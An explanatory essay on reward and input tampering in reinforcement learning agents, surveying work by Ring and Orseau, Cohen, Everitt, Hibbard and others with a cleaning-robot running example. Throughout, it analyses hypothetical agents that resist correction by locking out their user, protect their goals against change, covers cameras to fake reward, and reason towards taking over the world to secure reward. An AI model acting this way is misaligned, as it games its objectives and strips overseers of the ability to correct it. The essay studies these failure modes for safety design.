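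| Goal-seeking | Whether its observations meet a fixed test, the sooner the better | Feeds itself observations that pass the test |
| Prediction-seeking | Whether it predicted its next observation correctly | Feeds itself something easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | How many possible environments its observations have ruled out | Avoids relying on it |

Let *P* be the probability that the reward-seeking agent gives to the box existing, and let *r* be its average reward without using the box. Using the box is worth more than *P*, because the box delivers a reward of 1 if it exists. Not using it is worth less than *Pr* + (1 − *P*), even if the agent would get perfect reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*). If it earns 0.5 on average, it will do so by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists, and perhaps earlier.

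The goal-seeking agent has a fixed utility function, given by its designer, instead of a reward signal. It still uses the box because the function takes observations as its input. Each step of delay halves the value of success. If the agent needs ten steps to reach the goal without the box, and three fake observations would pass the test, it uses the box once it assigns the box a probability above 2⁻⁷, which is less than one percent.

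The prediction-seeking agent has reason to use the delusion box because a constant observation is easier to predict than the inner environment. Relying on the box would defeat the knowledge-seeking agent's purpose, since it can't learn anything about the inner environment from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue this for an agent that already knows its environment, and they expect a learning agent to end up behaving the same way. They describe most of their results as statements supported by arguments rather than proven theorems.

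The reward-seeking agent loses less by using the box than the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents do. It can overwrite the reward and leave the rest of its observation alone, so it keeps seeing the world. The other two generally have to replace the whole observation, which blinds them. Everitt and colleagues make a related point about input tampering. If an agent and its reward function share one camera, the agent may hold back from tampering because it needs the picture for steering. Giving the reward function its own camera removes that reason to hold back.

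All four agents have equally good models, so something other than the model must keep the knowledge-seeking agent away from the box. That agent isn't much use as a design, because it would also leave the trash alone except where the trash was informative. Heinisch makes a more practical suggestion, which is to use a utility function that scores patterns in the world instead of a reward. He calls it strictly harder to specify than a reward but strictly safer. A commenter replied that the agent has only sensory data to go on, so it is unclear how anyone would tell it the difference between real and apparent utility. The goal-seeking agent is evidence for the commenter's point, because it has a utility function and still deludes itself. Hibbard's answer was to compute utility from the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations.

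Ring and Orseau also let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. In the simplest case, the code can change only into that of a "simpleton", which takes the same action forever and makes the box output 0. An optimal reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact, because it can get its reward from the box as long as it controls the box.

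### Learning where reward comes from

These models assume an agent that already predicts tampering correctly, or that has explored enough to be nearly sure of it. A learner that has only received reward for clean floors might believe that clean floors produce the reward, so it would clean rather than tamper. *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced learner would learn that this belief is wrong. Cohen explains the argument in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

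The thought experiment assumes away the problem of choosing a good reward. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera films the display, software reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards in at least two ways. The *distal* hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the box, and the *proximal* hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera records. Both fit all the data, because nothing has yet come between the box and the camera. For the cleaning robot, the distal hypothesis is that reward depends on the trash on the floor, and the proximal one is that it depends on the trash in the picture.

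An agent that was sure of the distal hypothesis would try to make the world better. Cohen's argument that it will not stay sure, and that the result will be a catastrophe, rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so runs a test when the answer is worth more than the test costs.
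3. It does not begin with an overwhelming bias towards the distal hypothesis.
4. Testing is cheap.
5. The agent has enough possible actions that some of them would let it take over the world.
6. It will probably beat a weaker opponent in any contest that it is possible to win.

Under the first four assumptions, the agent experiments by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal hypothesis, so the best plan from then on is to control what the camera sees.

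Cohen needs the last two assumptions to conclude that this would lead to catastrophe. People would try to switch off an agent that held paper in front of its camera, so the agent gets more reward if they can't. It also always has a reason to make its reward more secure, because raising the probability of maximum reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷ is still an improvement, and its objective doesn't penalise the energy this takes. Cohen and Hutter wrote in an article for The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

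### How the assumptions hold up

Cohen himself gives a case in which the agent has an overwhelming bias towards the distal hypothesis. For a chess program, "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than a theory in which a computer on Earth simulates a chess game and somebody could interfere with the computer. A rational program would spend no time on the second theory. Cohen expects this bias to disappear for agents that do general work in the world, because they need detailed models of cameras and computers anyway, so the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity.

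AIXI's weighting shows how large the bias must be. Suppose the proximal hypothesis takes ten more bits to write down than the distal one, which makes it 1,024 times less likely at the start. The robot loses 10 points if a test with the cloth fails (−30 instead of −20) and gains 20 if it succeeds. For a single five-step job, the test is worthwhile only if the proximal hypothesis has a probability above one third, so the robot doesn't try it. Now suppose the robot does the job 1,000 times, with ten pieces of trash at the start of each. The possible gain grows to 20,000 points while the loss from one failed test stays at 10, so the test is worthwhile at any probability above about 1 in 2,000, and the robot tries the cloth. An eleventh bit would be just enough to stop it, but not if it had more jobs to do. A bias that prevents tampering in a short-lived agent may therefore fail if the agent runs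 for longer.

Designers could try to create the bias through training. One of the interviewers suggested covering the camera a few times and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the correction must also reach the agent through some signal, such as a button. The proximal hypothesis then becomes "reward is what the camera sees unless somebody presses the button", which is slightly longer but fits just as well. Cohen doesn't rule out that many such corrections could add up to a large enough bias. *Reward Function Design* describes the same ambiguity with negative reward for lying and stealing, which looks to a learner like negative reward for getting caught, and predicts that the learner will end up avoiding only getting caught.

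The assumption that testing sacrifices little reward is weaker when the agent's horizon is short. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards gives up a large share of them to run an experiment, and it has little time to benefit from the result. Cohen finds it hard to imagine that an agent would take over the world to improve its next hour. But he warns that if the agent could stop the clock that ends its hour, the relevant time would be how long it takes to break the clock.

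As with MONA, a short horizon doesn't prevent tampering that raises reward immediately, and it makes a robot that is unsure whether tampering will work more willing to try. When the robot plans only one step ahead, cleaning gives −8 and a failed covering gives −10, so it tries the cloth if the probability of success is above one fifth. When it planned five steps ahead, the threshold was one third.

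An agent could also violate the assumption about rational planning, and Cohen has designed one that does. It keeps several models that fit its past reasonably well and scores each plan by the worst prediction among them. When every option looks bad, it asks a human mentor to act in its place. Such a robot would use the distal hypothesis to score covering the camera with the cloth, which gives −30 at best, so it would keep cleaning for −20. This works only while the distal hypothesis remains among its models. If a visitor hung a coat over the camera and the robot received 0 in a room full of trash, it would have evidence against the distal hypothesis without running the experiment itself, and could then drop it. Cohen doubts that anyone would build such a cautious agent by accident, and he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that plan rationally.

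The claim that an agent would take over the world is much stronger than the claim that it would tamper with its reward. When the interviewers remarked that large groups of people had tried to take over the world and failed, Cohen agreed that it is hard. They also asked why the agent wouldn't just change the memory cell that holds its reward, which looks far easier. He answered that this alone would not secure future reward, because people would notice and shut the agent down, so it would have to stop them too. His answer applies to an agent with a long horizon, but an agent with a short one could change the memory cell and do nothing more.

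In the interview, Cohen also says he doesn't think other advanced systems could keep such an agent in check, because the agent could offer them permanent maximum reward for not interfering. That offer would work only on systems that maximise reward themselves, so his argument doesn't apply to systems of a different design.

Cohen also describes a way to make a takeover physically impossible. The agent and its operator sit in a sealed room, the agent can only display text, and its objective ends when the door opens. The agent might still tamper by manipulating the operator into giving undeserved reward, but most of the damage would be confined to the room.

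Another objection comes from Turner's argument that trained agents don't pursue reward. The objection doesn't apply to the standard planner, which maximises predicted reward by construction, but it bears on whether training would ever produce an agent that fits Cohen's assumptions. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should do in each new game. That observation arrives through a physical channel, which the agent can interfere with whether or not anyone calls the observation "reward". Similarly, a chatbot that tries to get remarks like "perfect, that's great" could tamper with its microphone.

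This reply is convincing for agents that must keep learning new goals while they work. It is less convincing for an agent that has finished training and no longer receives reward, because that agent can't run the experiment with the paper without seeing the result. Cohen accepts that this sometimes makes the test impossible, and expects agents without access to reward to be of limited use in some settings.

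The interviewers also raised Turner's comparison with evolution. Cohen answered that evolution is slow and can learn only from what has really happened, so it has not made people aim at spreading their genes. Sperm banks, for example, are too recent to have shaped human motives much. A training algorithm with a world model can simulate a world with sperm banks, find which policies do well there and adjust the agent before the situation arises. The same method would work for a room with a cloth in it. The world model then supplies the rewarded experience of tampering that a model-free learner would have to come across by accident.

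## Judging predicted futures by the current reward function

If a planner adds up predicted rewards, it gains by editing the reward program, because the edited program will produce all later rewards. A designer can remove that gain by making the planner score every predicted state with the reward function it has when it chooses.

### A change of one subscript

Let R(Sₜ; Θₜ) be the reward for state Sₜ under a reward function with settings Θₜ. The settings have a time attached because the agent, the user or an accident may change them. At time *k*, the standard planner maximises the expected value of

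R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ)

which uses whatever reward function is in force at each step. A current-reward-function agent maximises the expected value of

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ)

Both agents may correctly predict that the program will send 0 after an edit, but that 0 appears only in the first sum. The second agent might score higher if Θₖ were different, but it can't change Θₖ, because Θₖ comes before the action it is choosing.

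An ordinary reinforcement learning agent receives a reward for the state it has reached, but a current-reward-function agent must be able to find out what reward the present function would give to a predicted state. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* calls this "query access" to the reward function. The robot, for example, must run its counting program on a predicted room. In this section, suppose that the program counts the trash on the floor. If the program instead counted the trash in the camera picture, the robot would still cover the camera, because the design does not prevent input tampering.

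The agent doesn't strictly need a world model. The same post describes an experiment in a grid where, as in the puzzle game Baba Is You, pushing a word changes which objects earn reward. Diamonds earned reward at the start, but there were more rocks than diamonds. A standard agent quickly learned to push the word and collect rocks. The researchers then trained a model-free agent to estimate separately how many rocks and how many diamonds would end up in the goal area. At each moment, the agent maximised whichever of these the current reward description specified. This agent did not tamper, and although it collected less reward than the standard agent, it did much better at the diamond task.

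The experiment supports the view that what an agent scores matters more than whether it has a model. It depended on the designers knowing in advance that only rocks and diamonds would matter. According to the post, model-based algorithms should be easier to convert, probably because a planner with a world model can apply a new reward function to its predictions without first training a separate value function for it.

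### From Gödel machines to a theorem about self-modification

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the utility function that defines its goal. It makes a rewrite only after proving that doing so has higher utility than keeping its current code and continuing to search for proofs. It judges both options by its current utility function, so it can adopt a new utility function only if the change is an improvement according to the old one. For example, if the old function counts the trash in each room, the machine could replace it with one that returns 0 for every room only by proving that the replacement would lead to less trash.

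Schmidhuber also allows a looser rule, under which the machine makes a change as soon as it has proved that the change will not make things worse. The two rules differ only in ties, which will matter for one of the agents below.

These rules protect the utility function but not the information it receives. Schmidhuber's typical utility function is the expected sum of the machine's future reward inputs, and a cloth over the camera raises those inputs. Schmidhuber also mentions tasks in which the machine gets the most reward by repeating one pleasure-giving action forever. In such a case, the machine might delete most of its software, including the part that searches for proofs.

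Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) argues that reinforcement learning can define only agents that aim to maximise expected reward, which is not what people want from them. One of Dewey's alternatives is an agent that applies a utility function to its whole history of actions and observations instead of adding up a reward input. Everitt and colleagues name Schmidhuber and Dewey among the sources of current-reward-function optimisation. Schmidhuber contributed the rule that an agent should judge a change to its goal by its current goal, and Dewey separated the goal from the incoming reward.

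Schmidhuber's guarantee applies to a machine that rewrites itself only after finding a proof. Stephen Omohundro argued more generally in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would protect its goal, because it is more likely to achieve the goal if its future versions still have it. Hibbard then proved that an agent of this kind has at least one optimal policy that never modifies the agent. His proof does not rule out other policies that are equally good by the agent's measure but modify it badly.

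Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, closed this gap. In their model, every action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and a choice of the utility function or policy it will have at the next step. The agent can make any modification at any time, which exaggerates what a real machine could do. Utility at each moment lies between 0 and 1, and each later moment counts γ times as much as the one before. The model compares three agents:

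| Agent | Scores a future moment with | Assumes that later actions will follow | Attitude to modifying itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Its current policy (its future policy gives a similar result) | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | Its current utility function | Its current policy | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its current utility function | The policy it will have then | Avoids harmful changes |

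The hedonistic agent corresponds to the standard planner. Its best policy is to install a utility function that always returns 1, which gives the highest possible total, 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9. In the paper's example, a chess program that plays through a text interface finds a bug that lets it change its own utility function by submitting a command. After that, it only has to make sure that nobody changes the function back. In the worst case, the program becomes an agent whose only goal is its own survival, though it might instead be indifferent to whether people shut it down.

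The ignorant agent assigns the same value to any two policies that differ only in how they modify the agent, so it has no reason either to damage its own circuits or to avoid damaging them.

By the theorem about realistic agents, if the agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later installs will also act optimally by the original utility function. The proof goes one step at a time. If a new policy would act worse after even one possible observation, its expected score is strictly lower, because the agent assigns every observation a positive probability. The agent therefore doesn't install it. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code.

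This result applies to all optimal policies, whereas Hibbard's showed only that one safe policy exists. It covers only situations that the agent can reach by following its policies, and it assumes that the agent already knows which of its actions will modify it and how. The chess program would not change its utility function, but the theorem doesn't rule out that it would alter the chessboard program to report wins that never happened.

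### Two ways to predict later actions

In 2021, Everitt and colleagues applied these ideas to agents whose users can also change the reward function. A current-reward-function agent may then reverse its own work. For example, it might push rocks into a goal area for several steps, then push them out again to make room for diamonds after the reward function changes. Everitt and colleagues call this *time-inconsistency* (TI) and describe two variants of the design, which differ in whether the agent accounts for such reversals when it plans.

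A *TI-considering* agent predicts that it will later act to maximize whatever reward function it has by then, but judges the results by its current function. A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if it will always act to maximize its current function. These closely match the realistic and ignorant agents, respectively, described in 2016.

Suppose the cleaning robot can rewrite its reward program to return 0 for every room. Afterwards it would have no reason to clean, so assume that it would stop. The rewrite might take a whole step, or it might take no time because the robot can make it by radio before the first step. The three kinds of planner score the plans as follows:

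| Plan | Standard planner | TI-considering | TI-ignoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean from the first step | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Rewrite the program, taking one step | 0 | −50 | −30 |
| Rewrite the program, taking no time | 0 | −50 | −20 |

The TI-considering robot has to plan backwards from the last step. It works out what it would do there under each reward function it might have by then, uses the result to work out the step before, and so on. It predicts that after a rewrite it would never clean, so the total reward under its current function is −50, from ten pieces at each of the five steps. This planning requires a model of how its reward function might change, as well as a model of the room.

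The TI-ignoring robot needs only a model of the room. If rewriting its program takes one step, the robot predicts that it will start cleaning one step late and get rewards of −10, −8, −6, −4 and −2, for a total of −30. Cleaning immediately would total −20, so it doesn't rewrite the program. If rewriting takes no time, the plans tie at −20. The prediction is false in both cases, because after a real rewrite the robot would stop cleaning and the floor would stay dirty.

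A TI-ignoring robot can know that rewriting its reward function would make it stop cleaning, and can correctly tell someone so, even though its planner ignores that fact when scoring plans. Everitt and colleagues had already noted in 2016 that an agent could have a world model that includes self-modification and still optimise the ignorant objective.

Whether an agent is TI-considering or TI-ignoring may depend on its learning rule. Q-learning updates an estimate as if the agent will take the best next action. SARSA, a related method, uses the action the agent actually takes next, so anything that changes the agent's later behaviour also changes the estimate. Everitt and colleagues say earlier analyses suggest that some versions of SARSA may naturally be TI-considering, while methods such as Q-learning may be TI-ignoring.

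### Rocks and diamonds again

The two variants behave differently in the gridworld from the previous section. Until the agent visits the user, the reward function wrongly gives +1 for each of the two rocks and −1 for the diamond.

An optimal TI-considering agent avoids the parameter tiles and walks around the user to avoid being corrected. If it accepted the correction, its later self would deliver the diamond and leave the rocks, which its current reward function scores at −1, compared with +2 for delivering both rocks. It therefore delivers both rocks, for an intended reward of −2 per step, which is worse for the user than the −1 from the standard agent, which rewrites its reward function.

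The TI-considering design removes the agent's motive to change its reward function for higher reward, but gives it a motive to avoid having that function corrected, which is also reward-function tampering.

An optimal TI-ignoring agent also plans to deliver rocks at first, but it gains nothing from the extra steps needed to avoid the user. It crosses the user's tile, receives the correction and delivers the diamond, for an intended reward of 1. It succeeds partly because the user stands directly below its starting tile and a wall blocks the way to the right. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and would keep collecting rocks until somebody came to correct it.

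### Three assumptions behind the proofs

The earlier result about the standard agent, Claim 1, says that it may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function. The corresponding results for the two variants depend on assumptions about how the reward function is connected to the rest of the world:

1. *Private.* The reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions.
2. *Uninformative.* The reward function doesn't tell the agent anything about how the world will respond to its actions.
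3. *State-based.* The reward for a moment depends on the state of the world at that moment, and not on which reward function the agent has by then.

Under all three assumptions, the only instrumental goal a TI-considering agent may have concerning its reward function is to preserve it (Claim 2). The agent can accept a change if every policy optimal for the new function is also optimal for the old one. For example, doubling all the rewards doesn't change what the robot should do.

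According to Claim 3, a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function under the first and third assumptions. In the causal diagram of the TI-considering agent, a path runs from its first action through the later reward function, its later action and the state of the world to the score. The TI-ignoring agent plans as if its current reward function would determine the later action, which breaks this path.

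The assumption that the reward function is private fails when somebody reads it and reacts. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. Suppose a user inspects the cleaning robot's program and will switch the robot off at once unless the program rewards working quietly. Suppose also that a quiet robot removes one piece per step, scoring −9, −8, −7, −6 and −5. The TI-considering robot scores the change at −35 and being switched off at −50, so it rewrites its program. The TI-ignoring robot also rewrites its program, because it expects to keep cleaning at full speed, for a total of −20, while the user leaves it alone.

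The assumption that the reward function is uninformative fails when a change to it would reveal something about the world. Suppose the robot doesn't know whether batteries explode in its trash compactor. It could edit its reward function to count batteries as trash and watch whether the user rushes over to undo the edit. A TI-considering robot therefore has a reason to tamper if the information is worth more than the disruption. A TI-ignoring robot has no such reason, because its planner assumes it will not observe later reward functions.

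The state-based assumption fails if the reward function rewards the agent for having a particular reward function later. A manufacturer that wanted its robots to stay up to date might add one point for every step at which the program's version number was higher than the original. The robot could then raise its total from −20 to −15 by changing only the version number. Both variants would do this if the edit took no time.

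Everitt and colleagues accept that these assumptions often won't hold completely and recommend judging each case separately. The first seems especially hard to satisfy outside a simulation. Companies inspect, discuss and approve the objectives of the systems they deploy, so an objective can affect how people treat a system before it acts. How much this matters depends on whether the agent can predict those reactions and change what people see.

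### Resistance to correction and indifference to accidents

The TI-considering robot has the same reason to resist its user as to leave its program alone. Suppose the user notices that the robot throws away children's toys and wants to install a program that makes it stop until someone has sorted the floor. The robot's current reward function scores the future with that program at −50. If locking the door takes one step and keeps the user out, the robot can clean afterwards for a total of −30, so it locks the door. It would also do so if this took two, three or four steps, because the totals would be −38, −44 and −48. It makes no difference that the objects are toys, since the current function treats them as trash.

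The robot may also act before it knows whether the user will come. Let *p* be the probability that the user would install the new program before the first step. Cleaning with the door unlocked then has an expected score of −20 − 30*p*, and locking the door guarantees −30. The robot locks the door if *p* is above one third. If *p* is smaller, the possibility of correction lowers the expected score by less than spending a step on locking the door would.

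Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, makes a general argument of this form. If an agent treats its goal as settled, it can expect to achieve less of that goal when people have the power to override it. Depending on the drawbacks of each option, the agent might remove the people who hold this power, comply with them, influence them or make itself indispensable to them. A goal that includes human welfare rules out destroying people, but the agent could still arrange matters so that nobody ever uses the override.

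The TI-considering robot fits Clark's description, because its score doesn't depend on whether the user is right about the toys. The argument is theoretical, and Clark acknowledges that people dispute how common settled goals are in real systems. The incentive to resist correction also reverses if an agent is unsure of its objective and treats an override as evidence about it, under certain conditions on how well the agent and the people judge. The TI-ignoring robot may be just as sure of its current goal as the TI-considering robot, but its planner leaves out how the correction would change its later actions, so it doesn't resist.

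An agent meant to acquire its values gradually has a version of the same problem. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, points out that an agent's current values can affect how willing it is to learn new ones and whether it tries to manipulate the learning process. Everitt and colleagues (2016) similarly concluded that if learning works by changing the agent's utility function, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns. It may also remove its own exploration, because trying apparently worse actions usually lowers expected utility. The robot might delete the rule that makes it act randomly in one episode out of ten, even though that rule could have revealed an error in its world model.

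The TI-ignoring robot avoids the conflict with its user but doesn't protect itself from accidents. It scores leaving the door unlocked at −20 and locking it at −30, so it leaves the door unlocked. Suppose instead that a loose cable lies on the shortest route to the trash. Driving over it would reset the program to return 0 for every room, and going around it takes one extra step. The robot scores the direct route at −20 and the detour at −30, so it drives over the cable and then stops cleaning. The TI-considering robot scores the direct route at −50 and goes around.

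The TI-ignoring planner treats these cases the same because it ignores the later effects of a change to the reward function, whatever causes the change. A designer could fence off the cable, but the robot wouldn't take even one step to avoid it.

### Two judgements of the same indifference

The two papers disagree about whether this indifference is acceptable. In 2016, Everitt and colleagues treated it as a defect. They concluded that the possibility of self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent judges the future by its current utility function and also anticipates the effects of modifying itself. An ignorant agent meets only the first condition, and they warned that it might damage itself by accident. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues presented the TI-ignoring agent as a solution and suggested combining it with other safeguards. They said the choice between the variants depends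 on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

Much of the difference comes from what each paper measures. The 2016 paper judges an agent's performance by its first utility function, which it assumes describes what the designers want. In its model, only the agent can change that function, and nobody can repair it afterwards. Almost any change in behaviour is therefore a loss, and an agent that doesn't care about changes looks reckless. The 2021 paper distinguishes the reward function in the machine from the one the user intended, and lets the user replace a bad function with a better one. An agent that always kept its first function would therefore also keep any mistake the designer had made in it.

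Accidents are less serious when they can be repaired. After the TI-ignoring robot has driven over the cable, it still has no reason to stop the user from restoring the program, because Claim 3 also applies to its new reward function. The user can recover if somebody notices before the robot has done too much harm. This argument doesn't cover damage elsewhere in the machine, because Claim 3 concerns only the reward function. The ignorant agent of 2016 might also replace its whole policy or break its hardware, and it might then be impossible to correct.

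Ties are a weakness in either setting. "No instrumental goal to tamper" means that the robot gains nothing by rewriting the program, which doesn't guarantee that it will leave the program alone. In most situations, tampering takes some effort, such as an extra step, and this breaks the tie. But a rewrite that takes no extra effort scores exactly the same as leaving the program alone, so the robot's choice depends on how it breaks ties.

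A designer could subtract a small amount whenever the robot modifies itself, so that the free rewrite scored −20.1, lower than cleaning. Everitt and colleagues considered penalizing modifications in 2016 and thought it unnecessary for realistic agents. They added that some modifications are useful, such as those that make a program faster, and that it may be hard to write a utility function that allows only those. A small penalty might still be worthwhile for the TI-ignoring robot, but it would have to exclude changes made by the user. Otherwise the robot would gain by preventing those changes and would again have a reason to lock the door.

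The TI-ignoring variant seems the better starting point for a designer who expects to make mistakes in the reward function, as long as people watch the agent and protect the machinery from accidents. The TI-considering variant suits cases where the function is known to be right and nobody can reach the agent to repair it. Such cases are probably rare, at least for tasks that are hard to describe.

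### What the proofs leave out

The proofs do not correct a flawed reward function. If the program counts pieces of trash, the robot can still press all the trash into one lump during the first step, for a total of −5. Both variants prefer this to cleaning because the current function gives it a higher score. The TI-considering robot would also try to stop the user from fixing the flaw. If the repaired function would make it clean normally for the whole job, the current function scores the repair at −20. The robot would therefore rather lock the door for one step and then make the lump, for −10 − 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −14.

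Judging futures by the current reward function also doesn't prevent side effects. The robot's reward depends only on trash, so it loses no reward if it knocks over a vase on the way to the bin, and keeping the reward function unchanged doesn't fix this. Everitt and colleagues leave side effects and the wider problem of specifying a good reward function to other work.

They also restrict the analysis to *outer alignment*, which concerns whether the training objective is the right one. A trained system may pursue something else that always came with reward, as in Turner's example of the red object. A robot trained in rooms where all the trash was white paper might learn to throw away white paper, and so discard somebody's letters even though it leaves the reward program alone. A diagram that shows the robot maximising a trash-counting function would then misdescribe its goal.

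Both variants assume the planner has access to a reward function whose meaning is known. Many practical agents instead use a learned evaluator, which training can change after the agent has acted. Freezing the evaluator while the agent compares plans prevents the agent from scoring a plan with a future version, but it doesn't ensure the current version has learned to score plans by how well they accomplish the task.

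## Rewarding beliefs about the world instead of observations

If the cleaning robot's reward function counts the pieces of trash in the camera's picture, using its current reward function to judge the future doesn't stop the robot from covering the camera, because the unchanged function still counts 0 pieces in a black picture.

Everitt and colleagues explain why it is harder to repeat the earlier solution by scoring predicted rooms with the camera as it is now, uncovered. The robot can run the reward program on any picture it can generate, because the program takes a string of bits as input. But the camera's input is a whole room, and the robot can't show it an imaginary room to find out what picture would result.

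Under their definition, an agent tampers with its input if it changes the relationship between the reward function's inputs and the task-relevant features of the world beyond the range the designer intended. Some variation is harmless. For example, a camera mounted on a robot's head changes this relationship whenever the head turns. The definition has to mention task-relevant features because a camera with a photograph taped in front of it still accurately records what is in front of it, which is the photograph.

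A second version of the rocks-and-diamonds world illustrates the problem. The agent sees only four tiles, to its upper right, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Each visit to one special tile covers part of the view with a fake diamond, and each visit to another does the same with a fake rock. The fakes stay in view as the agent moves, until it tries to add a fifth, which clears them all. The agent gets the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, although it could do the real task by taking one step up and then pushing the real diamond to the right. Nothing in this world changes the reward function, so keeping that function fixed does not prevent this behavior (Claim 6).

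One remedy is to give the reward function the agent's full history of actions and observations. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, there is a reward function that gives reward only while the history matches that policy (Claim 7). But a designer who can write down the right policy hardly needs a reward function, and looser rules leave the agent ways to manipulate its observations. A penalty for covering the camera would deter the robot from using the cloth, for example, but the robot could still turn the camera to the wall or switch off the light.

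The history contains the evidence the reward function needs. If the robot saw ten pieces of trash, covered the lens and parked, its record implies that ten pieces are still on the floor.

### Computing utility from a model of the environment

In 2012 Hibbard proposed that an agent should draw this kind of conclusion before it computes any utility. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the method in two steps. The agent starts by inferring a model of its environment from its record *h* of actions and observations. It chooses the model *q* that maximises

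P(h | q) × 2^(−|q|)

where |q| is the length of the model in bits. The left-hand factor favours models that fit the record, and the right-hand one favours short models. AIXI keeps a weighted mixture of every program that fits, whereas this agent keeps only the best one.

The agent then computes utility as an expectation over the model's hidden states:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u(h, z)

Here *z* is one possible history of the hidden states, and the sum covers every history consistent with the record. For the robot, *z* specifies how many pieces lay on the floor at each step, including the steps when the picture was black. Suppose the lens is covered and under the model there is a 10 percent chance that a visitor has cleared the room. The utility for that step is 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 0 = −9. The picture affects this number only as evidence about the floor, and a picture that the robot blackened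 itself is not evidence that the floor is clean.

In one of Hibbard's two small examples, the environment has three on-off variables, *s*, *r* and *v*, which usually run through a cycle of seven configurations. One percent of the time, *s* takes the wrong value and disturbs the cycle. The agent can see *s* and *v* but not *r*, and gets a utility of 1 whenever it guesses *r* correctly. The agent also has a simple delusion box, which replaces both readings with values the agent chooses. Turning the box on makes the agent lose track of the cycle, so its accuracy drops from 99 percent to 50 percent and its expected utility per step from 0.99 to 0.5.

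The other example has a variable that the agent sees directly but has to predict one step ahead. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent can predict it on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, for an average score of 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. If it uses the box to feed itself false readings, the average falls to 0.5. It would use the box if its utility depended on the readings instead of the variable, because it could then set each reading to match its last prediction and score 1 every time.

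This second agent can distinguish the variable from its reading because the box can be turned off. If the agent overwrites the reading for one or two steps and then stops, the old value comes back, so something other than the reading must have stored it. A robot could similarly learn that trash still exists when the cloth makes its picture black, provided that the cloth sometimes comes off.

Hibbard proves that the agent in the three-variable environment will not use the box. The proof assumes that the agent has learned the true model and that the designer's description of the hidden variable correctly identifies *r* in that model. Hibbard argues that the first assumption becomes nearly certain as training gets longer. The proof also relies on the one percent of randomness, because the agent avoids the box only to keep its estimates accurate. In a fully predictable environment, an agent with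 a correct model no longer needs to observe the variable, and nothing in its utility function favours keeping its readings accurate.

The robot has a different reason to leave the camera alone. If it covers the lens and stops cleaning, the trash stays on the floor. If it could drop the cloth over the lens without losing any time and then clean perfectly from memory, it would score −20 with or without the cloth. This tie does no harm, since the room gets clean either way. If working blind made the robot miss even an occasional piece, it would keep the lens clear. Model-based utility therefore removes the reward for sensor interference that leaves the task undone, but it doesn't forbid interfering with sensors.

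### Wireheading without a reward signal

An agent with a utility function over hidden states receives no reward signal, so it is unclear what wireheading would mean for it. In a 2013 note comparing the rat's bar with the delusion box, Hibbard accepts that no precise analogy exists for such agents. He extends the term to any agent that chooses the delusion box, with or without a reward signal. Under this broader definition, agents with model-based utility functions avoid wireheading in his examples.

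The note also argues from introspection. Hibbard says he doesn't become a meth addict because his world model predicts that addiction would change his motives, and that he would then neglect his health and the people close to him. This example combines two protections. His present motives concern health and people rather than pleasant sensations, which is the idea behind model-based utility. He also judges the addicted future by his present motives, as a current-reward-function agent does. Someone who cared only about pleasure could judge the future the same way and still take the drug.

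Hibbard accepts that the method needs an accurate model but thinks this requirement adds little, because an agent with an inaccurate model will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. For example, an agent that models a pistol on the table as a hair dryer may shoot itself while trying to dry its hair. This reply is fair for errors that affect everything the agent does, but it is less convincing for a model that steers the robot well and predicts every picture correctly, yet is wrong about the trash under the cloth. Such a model would pass most tests of accuracy, and the robot's only visible fault would be in what it gets rewarded for.

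### The robot with a good and a bad belief state

Everitt and colleagues adapt Hibbard's idea to agents that summarise their history in a belief state. The belief state might be a list of probabilities for the possible states of the room, or the internal numbers of a neural network that processes one picture after another. The designer feeds it directly into the reward function, so observations affect reward only by changing the belief. In combination with the TI-ignoring design, the agent maximises

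E[R(Bₜ₊₁; Θₜ) + R(Bₜ₊₂; Θₜ) + … + R(Bₘ; Θₜ)]

where Bₜ₊₁ is the belief state one step ahead and Θₜ is the current reward function.

Suppose the robot's reward is minus the number of pieces it believes are on the floor, and that it still believes all ten are there after the picture goes black. If it covers the camera and stops, it predicts that it will believe there are ten pieces at each of the five steps, for a total of −50. Cleaning scores −20, so it cleans.

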